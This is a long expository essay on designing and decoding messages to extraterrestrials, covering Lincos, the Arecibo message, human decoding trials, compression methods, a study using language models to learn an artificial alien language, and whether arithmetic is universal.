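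The instructions work only if the partner is made of ordinary matter. Every kind of particle has an antiparticle with the opposite charge, and a world made of antimatter would have chemistry like ours and, as far as physicists can measure, emit light of the same colours. Its inhabitants would use anticobalt and a wire carrying positrons, the antiparticles of electrons. Their experiment would be the mirror image of ours, so they would mistake their right hand for their left and could not detect the error from the result.

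For a few years it seemed that nothing could, because physicists thought that the laws of nature would stay the same if one swapped left with right and matter with antimatter at the same time, a principle called CP symmetry. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and colleagues found that this isn't quite true for neutral kaons, short-lived particles made in accelerators. The longer-lived type of neutral kaon sometimes produces an electron when it decays and sometimes a positron. About 50.17% of these decays produce a positron and 49.83% an electron, wherever the experiment takes place and whatever the apparatus is made of.

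The partner can therefore check whether the more common of the two particles is also the one that orbits in their own atoms. It isn't in ours, so if it is in theirs, they are made of antimatter and should swap left and right in the cobalt instructions. One particle is only slightly more common than the other, so the partner would need to count roughly two million decays to be confident of the difference. They wouldn't need to reply, because a single message could include the instructions for both cases.

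Reasoning alone can't improve on an even chance here, but shared physics can remove the doubt completely by providing a difference that both sides can find, as the odd lever did in the lever game. But that difference doesn't settle which hand should come first. Our mathematicians usually draw their axes in a right-handed arrangement, but a left-handed one works just as well. The weak force isn't an obvious tiebreaker either, since when cobalt decays, most of the electrons spin in a left-handed sense and the antineutrinos emitted with them spin in a right-handed one.

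## Messages that teach their own code

The cobalt instructions for telling left from right are useful only to a partner who can read them. A writer can't expect unknown readers to know any of the words, but can arrange the message so that they can work out the code from the message itself. The readers then have to search for the code, which is easier than Schelling's game.

### Starting with numbers

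Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht University, designed the best-known language of this kind and published it in 1960 as *Lincos*, short for *lingua cosmica*. Its words are radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths. Freudenthal left the sound of most words undecided, since readers would have to learn them from examples anyway. *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026), on the history blog Shells and Pebbles, explains that the exceptions are numbers and lengths of time, which a radio signal can show directly, such as by using three pulses for three or a two-second pulse for two seconds.

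A message that teaches its own code can be ambiguous if it introduces two unknown words at once. Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, imagines sending four pulses, an unknown word POF, two pulses, an unknown word RIK, and six pulses. POF could mean "plus" and RIK "equals", but POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", so that 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. More sums of the same kind would not help, because a = c − b whenever a + b = c. Introducing one unknown word at a time solves the problem. Lines such as "4 RIK 4" establish that RIK means "equals", and the sums then show that POF means "plus".

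The table gives some early lines from the book, following Bassi's *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (1992). Familiar symbols stand in for the radio signals, and decimal numbers replace binary ones in the last two rows. The sender would transmit many similar examples of each line.

| What the sender transmits | What the reader should learn |
|---|---|
| ••••• > ••• | ">" means "greater than" |
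| •••• = •••• | "=" means "equals" |
| •••• + •• = •••••• | "+" means "plus" |
| ••••• = 101 | There is a shorter way to write five, using binary digits |
| 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, then 4 + 13 > 2 + 13, and finally 4 + a > 2 + a | "a" can stand for any number |
| ?x x + 2 = 7, then x + 2 = 7 → x = 5 | "?x" asks which number makes the statement true |

The sender uses algebra to teach logic. To introduce "implies", the sender transmits pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first, and puts the same new word between the formulas in each pair. Fractions such as one-third, whose binary digits repeat forever, can be used to introduce "and so on".

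All of this requires the reader to generalise. Latronico (2008) points out in *Communication Against Logical Form* that examples of "=" with 1 to 5 do not formally permit anyone to use it with 6. As with Goodman's "tottom" and "bop", the examples alone can't determine how to continue, so the reader has to assume that somebody chose them to make a point.

### Time and conversation

To teach words for time, the sender transmits a line made up of an unknown word, a long pulse, "equals", another unknown word and a number. The sender then repeats the line with pulses of other lengths and on other wavelengths. The number is proportional to the length of the pulse, whatever the wavelength, so the reader can infer that the new words mean "duration" and "second".

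Latronico mentions the objection that relative motion would distort these signals. Motion at 30 kilometres per second would stretch or shorten every pulse by about 0.01%, but the proportions would stay the same. A later lesson describes the wavelengths of light from hydrogen in the sender's units, so a reader could find and correct the error.

The most ambitious part of Lincos stages conversations, because talking is the one human activity that a sender can reproduce by radio. In a passage that Bassi translates, one speaker, Ha, asks another, Hb, which x makes 4x = 10. Hb answers 10/4, then 1/4, and Ha replies *Mal* each time. When Hb answers 5/2, Ha replies *Ben*. After many such exchanges, the reader should realise that Ha and Hb are speakers, and that *Ben* and *Mal* express approval and disapproval.

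Hb's first answer, 10/4, is correct, so Ha's reply of *Mal* can't mean "false", for which Lincos already has another word. Ha objects because Hb hasn't simplified the fraction. The example works only if readers can imagine someone disapproving of a true answer, and they may not share the preference for simplified fractions.

From here Freudenthal builds up to knowing, promising and politeness. He introduces the word "animal" through another character, Ba, who makes unintelligible sounds and can't count. He introduces distance through differences in how long messages take to travel between speakers. But he needed several hundred pages to teach about 200 words, not counting mathematics and logic. Nobody has transmitted the course, and he never published the second volume he had planned.

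### The Arecibo picture

On 16 November 1974, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a picture into space. According to *The Arecibo message of November, 1974* (1975), it consisted of 1,679 bits, transmitted at 2,380 MHz towards a globular cluster, a dense ball of stars about 25,000 light-years away. The transmission took less than three minutes and marked the end of a major upgrade to the telescope.

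Apart from 1 and 1,679, the only whole numbers that divide 1,679 are 23 and 73. Frank Drake, the main designer, expected readers to work out the picture's dimensions from these two primes, as the space magazine Supercluster reports. A reader who guesses that the bits fill a rectangle has two layouts to try. Only the one with 73 rows of 23 bits shows pictures.

The reader also has to choose how to fill the grid. The lines of bits can run across or down, each can run in either direction, and the reader can stack them in either order, which makes eight possibilities. Either of the two radio tones could represent the dark squares. With two possible grids, that makes 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 readings, or 5 bits, which would be easy to try in full. The eight ways of filling the correct grid produce the same picture, turned or reflected. Nothing in the picture shows which version is the mirror image, so the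 reader faces the Ozma problem again, though the picture is about equally readable either way.

A reader who missed the prime-number clue might still find the layout. Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, had a computer try every width from 10 to 100 and estimate how simple each arrangement was. A width of 11 ranked first on the raw estimates, but the correct width of 23 ranked first after they adjusted for the shape of the grid. In an earlier test on six other images, the method ranked the right width among the top three every time but first only four times.

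*Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) used a different measure of structure, which also scored the correct layout highest. A layout of 77 by 22 scored nearly as high, which is reasonable for a measure that includes no information about what humans or telescopes look like.

Even with the right layout, the reader has a lot left to guess:

- the bits form a flat picture, as opposed to text, sound or a computer program;
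- some marks are numbers, some are drawings, and some only show where a number starts;
- the numbers are in binary, and run down the page in some places and across it in others;
- 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15 refer to chemical elements, and the groups of five numbers below them count the atoms in parts of DNA;
- the number 14 beside the human figure is its height in wavelengths of the radio signal (14 × 12.6 centimetres, or 1.76 metres);
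- a few joined squares are the outline of a body, and the planet drawn out of line is where such bodies live.

Two numbers in the picture are nearly equal by coincidence, and a careful reader could sensibly conclude that they measure the same thing. The picture gives the number of units in human DNA as about 4.294 billion and the human population as about 4.293 billion, a difference of only 0.04%. Biologists now put the DNA figure at about 3.2 billion.

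### Sturdier symbols and programs

The Cosmic Call messages, which a telescope in Crimea sent to nearby stars in 1999 and 2003, combined lessons with pictures. According to Science Focus' *Alien contact*, the physicists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas derived their system from Lincos but drew each of their dozens of characters as a small image. The lessons began with numerals and went on to science and facts about the Solar System. A reader has to find the picture grid first, but can then compare the same character in many equations.

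Dutil and Dumas designed the characters so that a few wrong bits would not turn one into another. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part I* (2026) describes a universal language without this protection, which the English scholar John Wilkins published in 1668. Its word for cat is *zipi* and its word for jackal is *ziti*, so one wrong letter can turn one into the other. An English reader who reads about a knight on a "hotse" will probably still think of a horse, because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

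*A Beacon in the Galaxy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a successor to the Arecibo message that reuses many of these characters. The new message opens with runs of 0s and 1s that indicate the length of each line, so the reader doesn't have to factorise anything. It defines units of length and time using the hydrogen line, as the Pioneer plaque does, then covers chemistry, DNA and the Solar System's position. Jiang and colleagues left out art and language because they doubted that we would understand such things from another species, but they included drawings of people and a map of the Earth.

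Some of their other choices also look human. They planned to teach our base-ten numbers even though they thought the readers probably use another system, whereas Freudenthal switched to binary because aliens may not have ten fingers. They also wanted to date the message by giving the age of the universe to the nearest year. Astronomers know that age only to within tens of millions of years, so the date would include many meaningless digits, as the pulsar periods on the Pioneer plaque do.

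*The Last Arecibo Message* (2024), which came out of a student competition, leaves out human biology and gives more space to mathematics and astronomy. It is also longer, at 5,513 bits, again the product of two primes, 37 and 149.

Other designers have avoided pictures. One is Douglas Vakoch, who heads METI International, which studies how to message other civilisations. In 2017 he and his colleagues sent a message that explained time and radio waves by referring to the radio wave carrying it (Scientific American's *Researchers Made a New Message for Extraterrestrials*, 2022).

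CosmicOS is a message made of computer code that uses only four symbols: 0, 1, and an opening and closing bracket. Digits between brackets form numbers, and numbers between brackets form expressions, some of which define new operations. The reader can work out what a piece of code does by studying its parts or comparing examples of its inputs and results. Later parts of the message contain a simulated world to explore.

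A reader who can run the code can ask new questions, which Lincos doesn't offer a way to do. If an interpretation of the language reproduces all the results in the message, the reader can try it on inputs that the sender never mentioned. Lincos 2.0, which the Dutch astronomer Alexander Ollongren published in 2013, has a similar advantage because it uses systems of logic in which readers can check proofs themselves, without waiting centuries for a reply. But running a program or checking a proof can't show what its symbols refer to in the outside world.

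### What repetition can repair

Repetition protects a message against noise, and it can also correct a wrong interpretation. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a wrong reading is 1,000 times as likely as the right one. The right reading fits every line, while the wrong one fits each new line only one time in ten, by luck. Each line that fits both therefore makes the right reading ten times as likely relative to the wrong one:

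odds after k lines = (1/1,000) × 10ᵏ.

After three lines the two readings are equally likely, and after six the right one is 1,000 times as likely. A single line that doesn't fit the wrong reading rules it out. A reader can this way correct an initial mistake about what a word means, how long a second is, how to write numbers in binary or how wide a picture is.

This fails when both readings fit every line equally well, because the 10 in the formula becomes 1 and adding lines makes no difference. More sums won't help a reader distinguish the two readings of POF and RIK, and more copies of the Arecibo picture won't show which version is the mirror image. A different kind of example can sometimes settle the matter, as "4 RIK 4" does. But adding more kinds of material makes a message more complex, which *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) suggests would probably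 make it harder to decode.

Repetition also can't help if the right reading never occurs to the reader. Someone whose species doesn't use flat outlines to represent solid bodies could receive the human figure a thousand times and still see only a pattern. The reader must also make other assumptions before any example is useful, such as that somebody is trying to be understood and that a longer pause marks a bigger break. Freudenthal thought pauses needed no explanation and assumed from the start that his readers would be mentally similar to us.

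### Do the messages mirror their makers?

Critics argue that these designs reflect human habits more than universal ones. Vakoch told Scientific American that even if aliens can see, "there is so much culture embedded in the way we represent objects." He would still send pictures, but he wouldn't assume that anyone will understand them.

SETI researchers have often compared decoding an alien message to Renaissance Europe's recovery of ancient Greek learning. The anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley think Egyptian hieroglyphs are a useful warning. As Vakoch (2014) summarises their argument in *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, European scholars deciphered hieroglyphs with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same text in a language they could already read, and we can't expect aliens to have an equivalent for us.

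The messages' contents partly support the critics. The Arecibo picture ends with a drawing of the telescope that sent it, which led the anthropologist Kathryn Denning to call the message "kind of a love letter to the telescope" in Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* (2024). Freudenthal, who was deeply involved in mathematics education, introduced human behaviour through a mathematics lesson. In *The Cosmic Language*, Lentink (2025) argues that talking to aliens was only one of Freudenthal's several goals for Lincos.

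Lincos shows only numbers and time directly, and Shells and Pebbles suggests that this reflects the influence of Freudenthal's mentor, the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that numbers come from our basic intuition of time. A simpler explanation is that a sender can show examples of both, which is the reason Latronico gives for starting with numbers. Readers can count and time radio pulses but can't learn much else from them without a code. The British scientist Lancelot Hogben had also started with numbers in a 1952 proposal called Astraglossa, and historians don't know whether Freudenthal had heard of it. If he hadn't, the two designers converged because they faced the same problem, though they also shared a scientific culture.

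Designers reply that anyone able to receive a radio message must already have much in common with us. Jiang and colleagues argue that such a reader would have to understand mathematics and physics. CosmicOS adds that detecting the message would probably take good hardware, so the reader is likely to have a computer. This is a good reason to expect readers to know about hydrogen and be able to search a signal for patterns.

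Aliens who share our physics may still not understand our drawings and notation. Scientific American considers the last pages of the Beacon message, with their human figures and maps, probably the most interesting to aliens and the least likely to make sense. *A geometric framework for interstellar discourse on fundamental physical structures* (2024) tries to avoid letters by using brackets around empty spaces, with arrows pointing up or down. Its authors think advanced readers would probably understand these symbols, but admit they can't prove it. Even a shared culture may not be enough, since most of the scientists to whom Drake posted an early picture message couldn't read it.

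## What happened when people tried to decode such messages

Several designers have tested their messages on people who didn't know the code. Frank Drake mailed a picture to colleagues in the early 1960s. For *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009), Busch wrote a message made of symbols and Reddick decoded it. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a public challenge to decode a much longer message. In May 2023 a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message for the art project A Sign in Space.

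| Trial | Length | Readers | Help | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 551 bits | Nine scientists | No known hints, but all had attended a meeting on the subject | Unknown | One found the picture |
| Busch and Reddick | About 75,000 bits, most of them repeated | One physicist | A warning that it was not a picture grid | About 12 hours | Nearly everything |
| Heller | 1,902,341 bits | Anyone online | Six questions, three hints and a leaked solution | Up to 38 days | 66 correct entries, about half of them independent |
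| A Sign in Space | About 66,000 bits, hidden in a 4.8-gigabyte recording | About 5,000 volunteers | None after the broadcast | 10 days for the bits, a year for the picture | The picture, but no agreed meaning |

### Drake's picture

Drake's 551 bits, arranged in a 19 × 29 grid, formed a picture of a person, the Solar System, and atoms of carbon and oxygen. According to Scientific American, Barney Oliver, the engineer who proposed the water hole, was the only recipient who worked out how to read it. He replied with bits that formed a martini glass with an olive in it. His reply shows that he had found the grid, but not how much of the picture he had understood. Heller adds that an electronics engineer also decoded the message about a year later, after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code-breakers.

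A reader who thinks of a black-and-white picture has only 32 readings to try, as with the Arecibo message. The other recipients presumably never thought of a picture or didn't spend much time on the puzzle. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* reports that Drake later gave the Arecibo message itself to colleagues, and none could interpret it.

Reddick, by contrast, found one of the Cosmic Call picture messages trivial to decipher, because she only had to adjust the width of her text editor's window until the pictures appeared. But she already knew that earlier messages had used picture grids, so she could skip the step that had probably defeated most of Drake's colleagues.

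### Twelve hours with a message in symbols

Busch's message used words of eight digits in base four. Reddick received a copy missing the first 10–20% and with small gaps later, as if a telescope had found the signal late and sometimes stopped working. She used mostly pencil and paper, and replaced each word with its meaning once she had worked it out.

Two words were far more common than the rest and occurred almost equally often. One of them often came directly before the other, but never directly after it. Reddick realised that they were brackets, because ")(" occurs wherever one statement ends and another begins, while "()" would be an empty statement. Inside the brackets, she found one word that stood between identical numbers and another that stood between different ones, so these had to mean "equals" and "does not equal". From there she worked out arithmetic, decimals and algebra.

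The message mistakenly gave e as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. A later line gave the correct value of e², so a reader could have found the error by comparing the two lines, even without knowing e.

The hardest step was from mathematics to physics. Busch introduced physics with pure numbers that any physicist should recognise, such as the fine structure constant and the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, and then used them to define units of measurement. The rest of the message was easier once Reddick had recognised the units. It covered atoms, molecules, the Sun and the planets, and ended with the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere as a sign of life. She sometimes took shortcuts, such as recognising the chemical formula for water and using it to work out the symbols around it.

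Five undergraduates also tried the message for up to an hour each. Three identified the brackets, and two of those worked out the signs for "equals" and "does not equal" and how to read whole numbers. This suggests that the opening lessons were reasonably clear, but the evidence that the whole course works comes from only one person. Reddick and Busch were both scientists at Californian universities, and Reddick knew the Sun's composition beforehand, which they acknowledge slightly compromised the test.

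### A challenge with questions attached

Heller's message filled seven pages, each 359 by 757 dots. The first page marked out the frame, the second counted from 0 to 756, and the third listed the first 757 prime numbers. The other four showed a wave, an alien, a transmitter and some planets. Each picture had two numbers above it, one for a length and one for a time.

Heller based the units on Planck's but used h instead of ħ, which is also one of the differences between rival versions of Wright's frequency comb. Some participants noticed that the units were about 2.5 times too large. This did little harm, because the length above the wave was the signal's wavelength, which they already knew and could use to work out the scale.

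The times were more ambiguous. Many people took the number above the wave to be its period, the time one wave takes to pass. Heller meant it as the 50 years the message had spent travelling, though he admits the period would have been a more plausible choice. Under the period reading, the aliens would live about 8 nanoseconds instead of 180 years.

Participants had good reason to reject that reading, because one of Heller's six questions asked for the aliens' typical lifetime and one of the hints mentioned the 50 years. A real message would not come with a list of questions about its contents. Heller says no one has yet shown that people would interpret the numbers correctly without the questions.

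The count of 66 correct entries also overstates how many people solved the puzzle alone. Somebody posted a solution on Reddit on 7 May 2016, 11 days after the challenge began. Few entries before that date were correct, but most later ones were.

### Finding the bits, the picture and the meaning

A Sign in Space was more like a real detection because its organisers refused to help people decode the message. The artist Daniela de Paulis wrote the message with a programmer and an astronomer, and the European Space Agency's ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter transmitted it. Three observatories on Earth recorded the signal and released the data.

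Volunteers first had to separate the message from the spacecraft's ordinary data. They knew when the broadcast would arrive and could compare it with the orbiter's earlier transmissions, which helped them spot an unusually large data packet. According to ESA, an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message in 10 days. It was an image of white dots in five clusters, which they named the Starmap.

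Finding the picture hidden in the Starmap took another year. The key was a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. Scientific American reported in 2023 that volunteers had already suggested cellular automata and molecules. Both ideas were right, but they were among dozens of others, including Morse code and a map of the stars, and nobody could tell which to pursue.

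Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer who had experimented with cellular automata for decades, solved the puzzle with his daughter Keli in June 2024. DePaulis quotes his description of the method in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*. Whenever a block of 2 × 2 cells contains exactly one white dot, the dot moves one place anticlockwise around the block. The boundaries between blocks then shift and the process repeats. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots form diagrams of five amino acids, which make up proteins. In Chaffin's simulation, the picture lasted only a tenth of a second.

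The Chaffins told Nicioli in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* that they had spent thousands of hours on the problem. They took the rule from instructions at the start of the message, but they needed human knowledge to recognise the resulting diagrams. These show atoms as groups of 1, 6, 7 or 8 dots and bonds as single or double lines, a notation Ken Chaffin knew from school chemistry classes.

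People have not agreed on what the message means. The rule also works in reverse, so the animation could show molecules forming or falling apart. Ken Chaffin liked the idea that it represents life spreading through the universe, while Keli Chaffin suggested that the aliens might just be saying hello.

This disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the message may have no single intended meaning. Green Bank Observatory's *When Aliens Call Who Will Answer the Phone* explains that de Paulis wanted to encourage many interpretations. The designers have not confirmed any of them. Still, even though the senders and readers belonged to the same species and had learned the same chemistry, decoding the picture correctly was not enough for the readers to work out why anyone had sent it.

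### Knowing when a guess is right

The readers in these trials made progress when they could check their guesses. The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan built a theory of communication on this idea, beginning with *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008). In their basic example, Alice wants the answer to a hard problem that Bob can solve, but she doesn't know his language.

Alice goes through every program that could translate between her and Bob, starting with the shortest, and uses each one to question him. She accepts an answer only if she can verify it with Bob's help. A wrong translation can waste her time, but it will almost never convince her of a false answer. If a working translation exists, she eventually finds one.

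The drawback is that the search can be very long. There are about a million possible programs of 20 bits and about 10³⁰ of 100 bits, so each extra bit in the right translator roughly doubles the work. Juba and Sudan showed that Alice can't avoid a long search in general. For example, Bob might ignore everyone who doesn't start with a secret password, and she would have to try the passwords one by one.

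With Oded Goldreich, they extended the theory to other goals in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2012). Alice needs reliable feedback about whether she is achieving her goal, but she doesn't need to know what Bob's words mean. A tourist in a café could try one phrase after another until a cup of tea arrives. The theory also assumes that Bob will help anyone who addresses him in the right way, and that Alice's failed attempts do no lasting damage, which may not hold if the tourist accidentally insults the waiter.

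Replies from another star take too long for a reader to check translations with the sender, so the reader has to find other ways to check them.

Busch's message contained many such checks. If Reddick had confused "equals" with "does not equal", many lines of arithmetic would have been false. She could also compare the mass and temperature of the object described near the end with those of the Sun. The Chaffins had a different kind of check, because scattered dots are very unlikely to form five neat molecules by accident.

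These checks confirm a code or a factual claim, but not necessarily a purpose. *Beyond the Beacon* (2026), a discussion of what might follow a detection, similarly treats interpreting a message as a separate problem from recovering its contents, and warns that people who are good at one may not be good at the other. Readers could test some interpretations against nature, though this might take years. But no experiment could show whether the five amino acids were a greeting, a recipe or a warning.

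### Recovering a layout by compression

A computer can sometimes find the structure of a message without reading any of it, as the searches for the Arecibo picture's width showed. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, which looks for the layouts with the shortest descriptions. In a picture, neighbouring dots often have the same colour or form regular patterns. Most wrong widths separate these neighbours, which makes the picture look more random than it does at the right width.

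Nobody can calculate the shortest possible description exactly, so the method estimates it. It divides each layout into blocks of 4 × 4 dots and looks each block up in a table of patterns that very small computer programs produce. A block counts as simple if such programs produce it often. The method then adds up the estimates to score the whole layout, and a layout with a low score is a likely candidate.

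Errors in reception can hide this clue. When Zenil and colleagues replaced about 3% of the Arecibo bits at random, the score still dipped slightly at the right width, but with more errors the dip disappeared. The method tolerated far more noise when they enlarged every dot into a 6 × 6 square. A sender could get the same benefit by enlarging the picture before sending it, but the message would be 36 times as long.

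The method assumes that the message has patterns to find, that the sender isn't trying to mislead the receiver, and that the right layout is among those the computer tries. A well-compressed or encrypted message looks random at every width, so no layout would stand out. A search through different widths might have recovered the Starmap's shape but would not have revealed the amino acids, which appear only after another program has run for thousands of steps.

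Even a clear pattern may not be a message, since instruments and interstellar space can also create patterns. The computer scientist John Elliott looks for more specific signs of communication. *Teaching Machines to Recognize a Message From the Stars* (Blue Marble Space, 2026) describes how he compares human languages, dolphin whistles and languages invented by robots to find mathematical features they share.

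People can also find structure by looking for a short program that would generate the data. In one online contest, the organiser posted a file of binary digits and asked readers to work out the program behind it. The program started with a list of three numbers and kept adding to the end of it. It took two small numbers from the list, a and b, and added ab + 1, a − b and b − a. When it came to a larger number, it added half of that number instead. The organiser allowed two weeks, but readers found the complete rule in two days.

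The solvers had an advantage that no alien would have, because the numbers were in the standard 64-bit format that most computers use for decimals. In *Contest An Alien Message*, one solver wrote that recognising this "saved me a lot of time". Many other readers had reportedly dismissed the possibility because the contest's story involved aliens. The solvers also didn't have to find a meaning, since the numbers referred to nothing outside the program.

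These results help explain why readers recover structure more easily than meaning. The right structure makes many bits fit together, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the sender. Meaning depends on how the symbols relate to the outside world, so to recover it the reader needs some independent knowledge of what the sender was describing.

### Language models as aliens and interpreters

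A reader who can ask questions is more likely to find out what a word means. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) tested this with an artificial alien language. The language described a world of 32 scenes, which differed in shape, colour, movement and number of objects. It had single words for combinations such as "red and fast", words for odd and even numbers, and no words for shapes. A computer program tried to learn it from a speaker, which was either another program or OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini.

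One test deliberately made the word ZUMU, which meant "red and fast", ambiguous. The learner could only watch scenes in which this meaning and "red triangle" gave the same result, so it had no way to tell them apart. Its tie-breaking rule happened to favour "red triangle", and it therefore chose the wrong meaning in all 50 runs.

The researchers then let a more careful learner choose scenes for the speaker to describe. For example, it could ask about a fast red circle, which would be ZUMU only under the correct meaning. This learner ruled out "red triangle" in every run, after 41 exchanges on average. It identified the right meaning in 28 runs and left the word undecided in the other 22. When the researchers removed every scene that could separate the two meanings, the learner listed both as possible in 9 runs and gave no answer in the other 41.

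People reading a message from space are like the learner that can only watch. They can look for a passage that rules out one of their readings, but they can't ask for one. If several meanings remain possible, they can say so instead of choosing the one that seems simplest.

Cordella and Cappelli also used language models to suggest meanings that the learner had not considered. The word NUR meant that a scene had more objects than the one before, and GUMO meant either an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles. The learner normally considered only single features and pairs of features, so it could not find either meaning. It solved these words in 18% of cases with suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 72% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The program checked every suggestion against earlier scenes and asked the speaker about new scenes, and it never accepted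 a wrong meaning.

These percentages don't show the limit of what AI systems can do. Newer models would probably do better, and Sonnet's success with NUR rose from 0% to about 90% when the researchers changed the instructions and the software that read its answers. The larger limitation is that the aliens had too much in common with the learner. The learner already knew which features scenes could have, and the language model playing the alien read English descriptions of the scenes.

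*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AI systems also solved dozens of historical ciphers in autumn 2026. However, those ciphers encoded human languages that the systems had learned. The readers in the trials of interstellar messages were likewise all humans, or programs that humans had written or trained on human text. Heller points out that a realistic test would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently, and modern communications have left no such pair on Earth.

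## Whether counting and computation have a natural notation

We have no second civilisation to test, but we can use computers to explore very simple processes. If the same idea keeps appearing in the simplest ones, any mind that tries simple ideas first may find it too. Minsky used this argument to predict that aliens would have our arithmetic, which most designers of interstellar messages also assume.

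### Minsky's search through small machines

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple kind of computer, now called a Turing machine. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the possible tables, starting with the smallest, and looked at what each machine did.

Of the first few thousand machines, some just stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, over and over. People count with tally marks in the same way, so Minsky saw these "A-machines" as the beginnings of arithmetic.

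Some larger machines do something similar, but not identical, to counting. Minsky expected even the simplest of these to be so complicated that a mind would find many A-machines first. He called the general idea the sparseness principle, which holds that if fairly simple processes produce two similar things, those things will tend to be identical.

There are very few short sets of rules, so most results have no short rules of their own. Suppose a short program prints a list of 1,000 binary digits. Another 1,000 lists differ from it in one digit, but a program that prints one of those usually has to specify which digit to change, which takes about 10 more bits.

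Arithmetic is similarly hard to change slightly. As a child, Minsky tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of just plus and minus, and every attempt failed. Leaving out a number doesn't work either. If we drop 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5, 7 and 9 have to be even, and we have only renamed the ordinary numbers. We can treat 139 and 145 as the same number, but then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 = 3. Minsky thought such a system useless for keeping track of real things. We do use one for the days of the week, which repeat every seven days, but a shepherd couldn't use it to count a large flock.

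The search is weak evidence. Under one common definition, there are 64 Turing machines with one internal state and two symbols, 20,736 with two states and about 17 million with three, so a search of a few thousand covers only the very smallest. The tape may also have favoured counting, because a machine that moves along an empty tape and marks every square is already an A-machine. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating on squared paper, so the search started from a human idea of a simple step.

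### Whether aliens would use our arithmetic

In *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2021) describes his findings from a different collection of simple programs, mostly cellular automata, the kind of program used to hide the picture in A Sign in Space. He asked when an observer can predict what a program will do without running every step.

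The most common shortcuts come from patterns that repeat or are nested, with small copies inside larger ones. Arithmetic works well for repeating patterns. If a pattern repeats every 7 steps, step 702 will look like step 2. For nested patterns, the shortcut treats the step number as a string of binary digits rather than as a quantity. Most other shortcuts are faster programs that have nothing to do with numbers. This doesn't contradict Minsky's result, because Minsky asked what small machines do, while Wolfram asked how to predict them. But Wolfram's results make counting look like one useful idea among several.

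Wolfram thinks that numbers come from the way we observe the world. We can count things only if we see them as separate objects of the same kind. Someone in the jungle who knows each of their dogs by name, for example, may never think of them as a group to count. A large AI system might not need numbers internally either. But he concedes that aliens who arrived in a starship would have to see the universe much as we do, which might make numbers inevitable for them too. Devito (2010), in *Alien Mathematics*, similarly expects us and aliens to share the mathematics that is useful in physics and astronomy. His argument covers anyone who could build a radio transmitter, but not every possible mind.

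Wolfram is more sceptical about which parts of mathematics aliens would consider basic. The Pioneer plaque, the Arecibo message and Lincos all use binary numbers, whose present importance Wolfram (2016), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, calls a "historical accident". He doubts that François Viète, the sixteenth-century founder of modern algebra, would have seen the point of them, though they look obviously simple to us. The ancient Chinese *I Ching* contains something like binary numbers, but hardly anyone cared about them until we had computers.

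Wolfram makes a similar argument about prime numbers in *A New Kind of Science*. Many simple systems can generate primes, so a list of them doesn't prove that the sender is intelligent. He also doubts that every advanced mind would find primes significant, because very little human technology depends on them. He overstates this, since much of the encryption on the internet uses large primes. But that use dates only from the 1970s, which supports his broader point that our view of what matters in mathematics can change quickly. A note to the book describes a proposal from the 1820s, by scientists including Carl Friedrich Gauss, to signal to the Moon by cutting clearings in a forest to illustrate Pythagoras' theorem.

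Some philosophers doubt that aliens would share even our elementary mathematics. Boudewijn de Bruin, in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that mathematics could be true everywhere without everyone using it. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined people pricing wood by the area a pile covers instead of its volume. If they restacked a pile twice as high on half the ground, the same wood would cost half as much.

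These people would find our way of measuring wood odd, but they still measure areas, multiply and count money, so they could probably follow a message that taught arithmetic. De Bruin acknowledges that such stories may hint at a different culture without describing one consistently. He argues more convincingly that arithmetic grew out of activities such as sharing nuts, and geometry out of dividing land, so a mind that never handled separate objects might have no use for either.

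If strangers do use whole numbers, they probably mean the same thing by them. The standard axioms of arithmetic don't guarantee this, because they also fit infinitely many systems that contain extra numbers. But in 1959 the logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no computer program can do addition in any of those systems. So two strangers who can both write a program to add have the same numbers, much as Minsky's principle predicts.

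### One idea of computation, many languages

Strangers can share arithmetic and still write it differently. Minsky's A-machines all did the same thing, but they had different tables of rules.

The history of computing shows the same pattern. In 1936, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church separately published definitions of what can be computed. Turing's used a machine with a tape, while Church's used the lambda calculus, a notation that builds functions out of other functions. Turing then showed that the two definitions cover the same calculations. That same year, a third logician, Emil Post, independently described a process much like Turing's. All three arrived at the same idea of computation but expressed it in two very different ways, even though they knew the same kind of mathematics.

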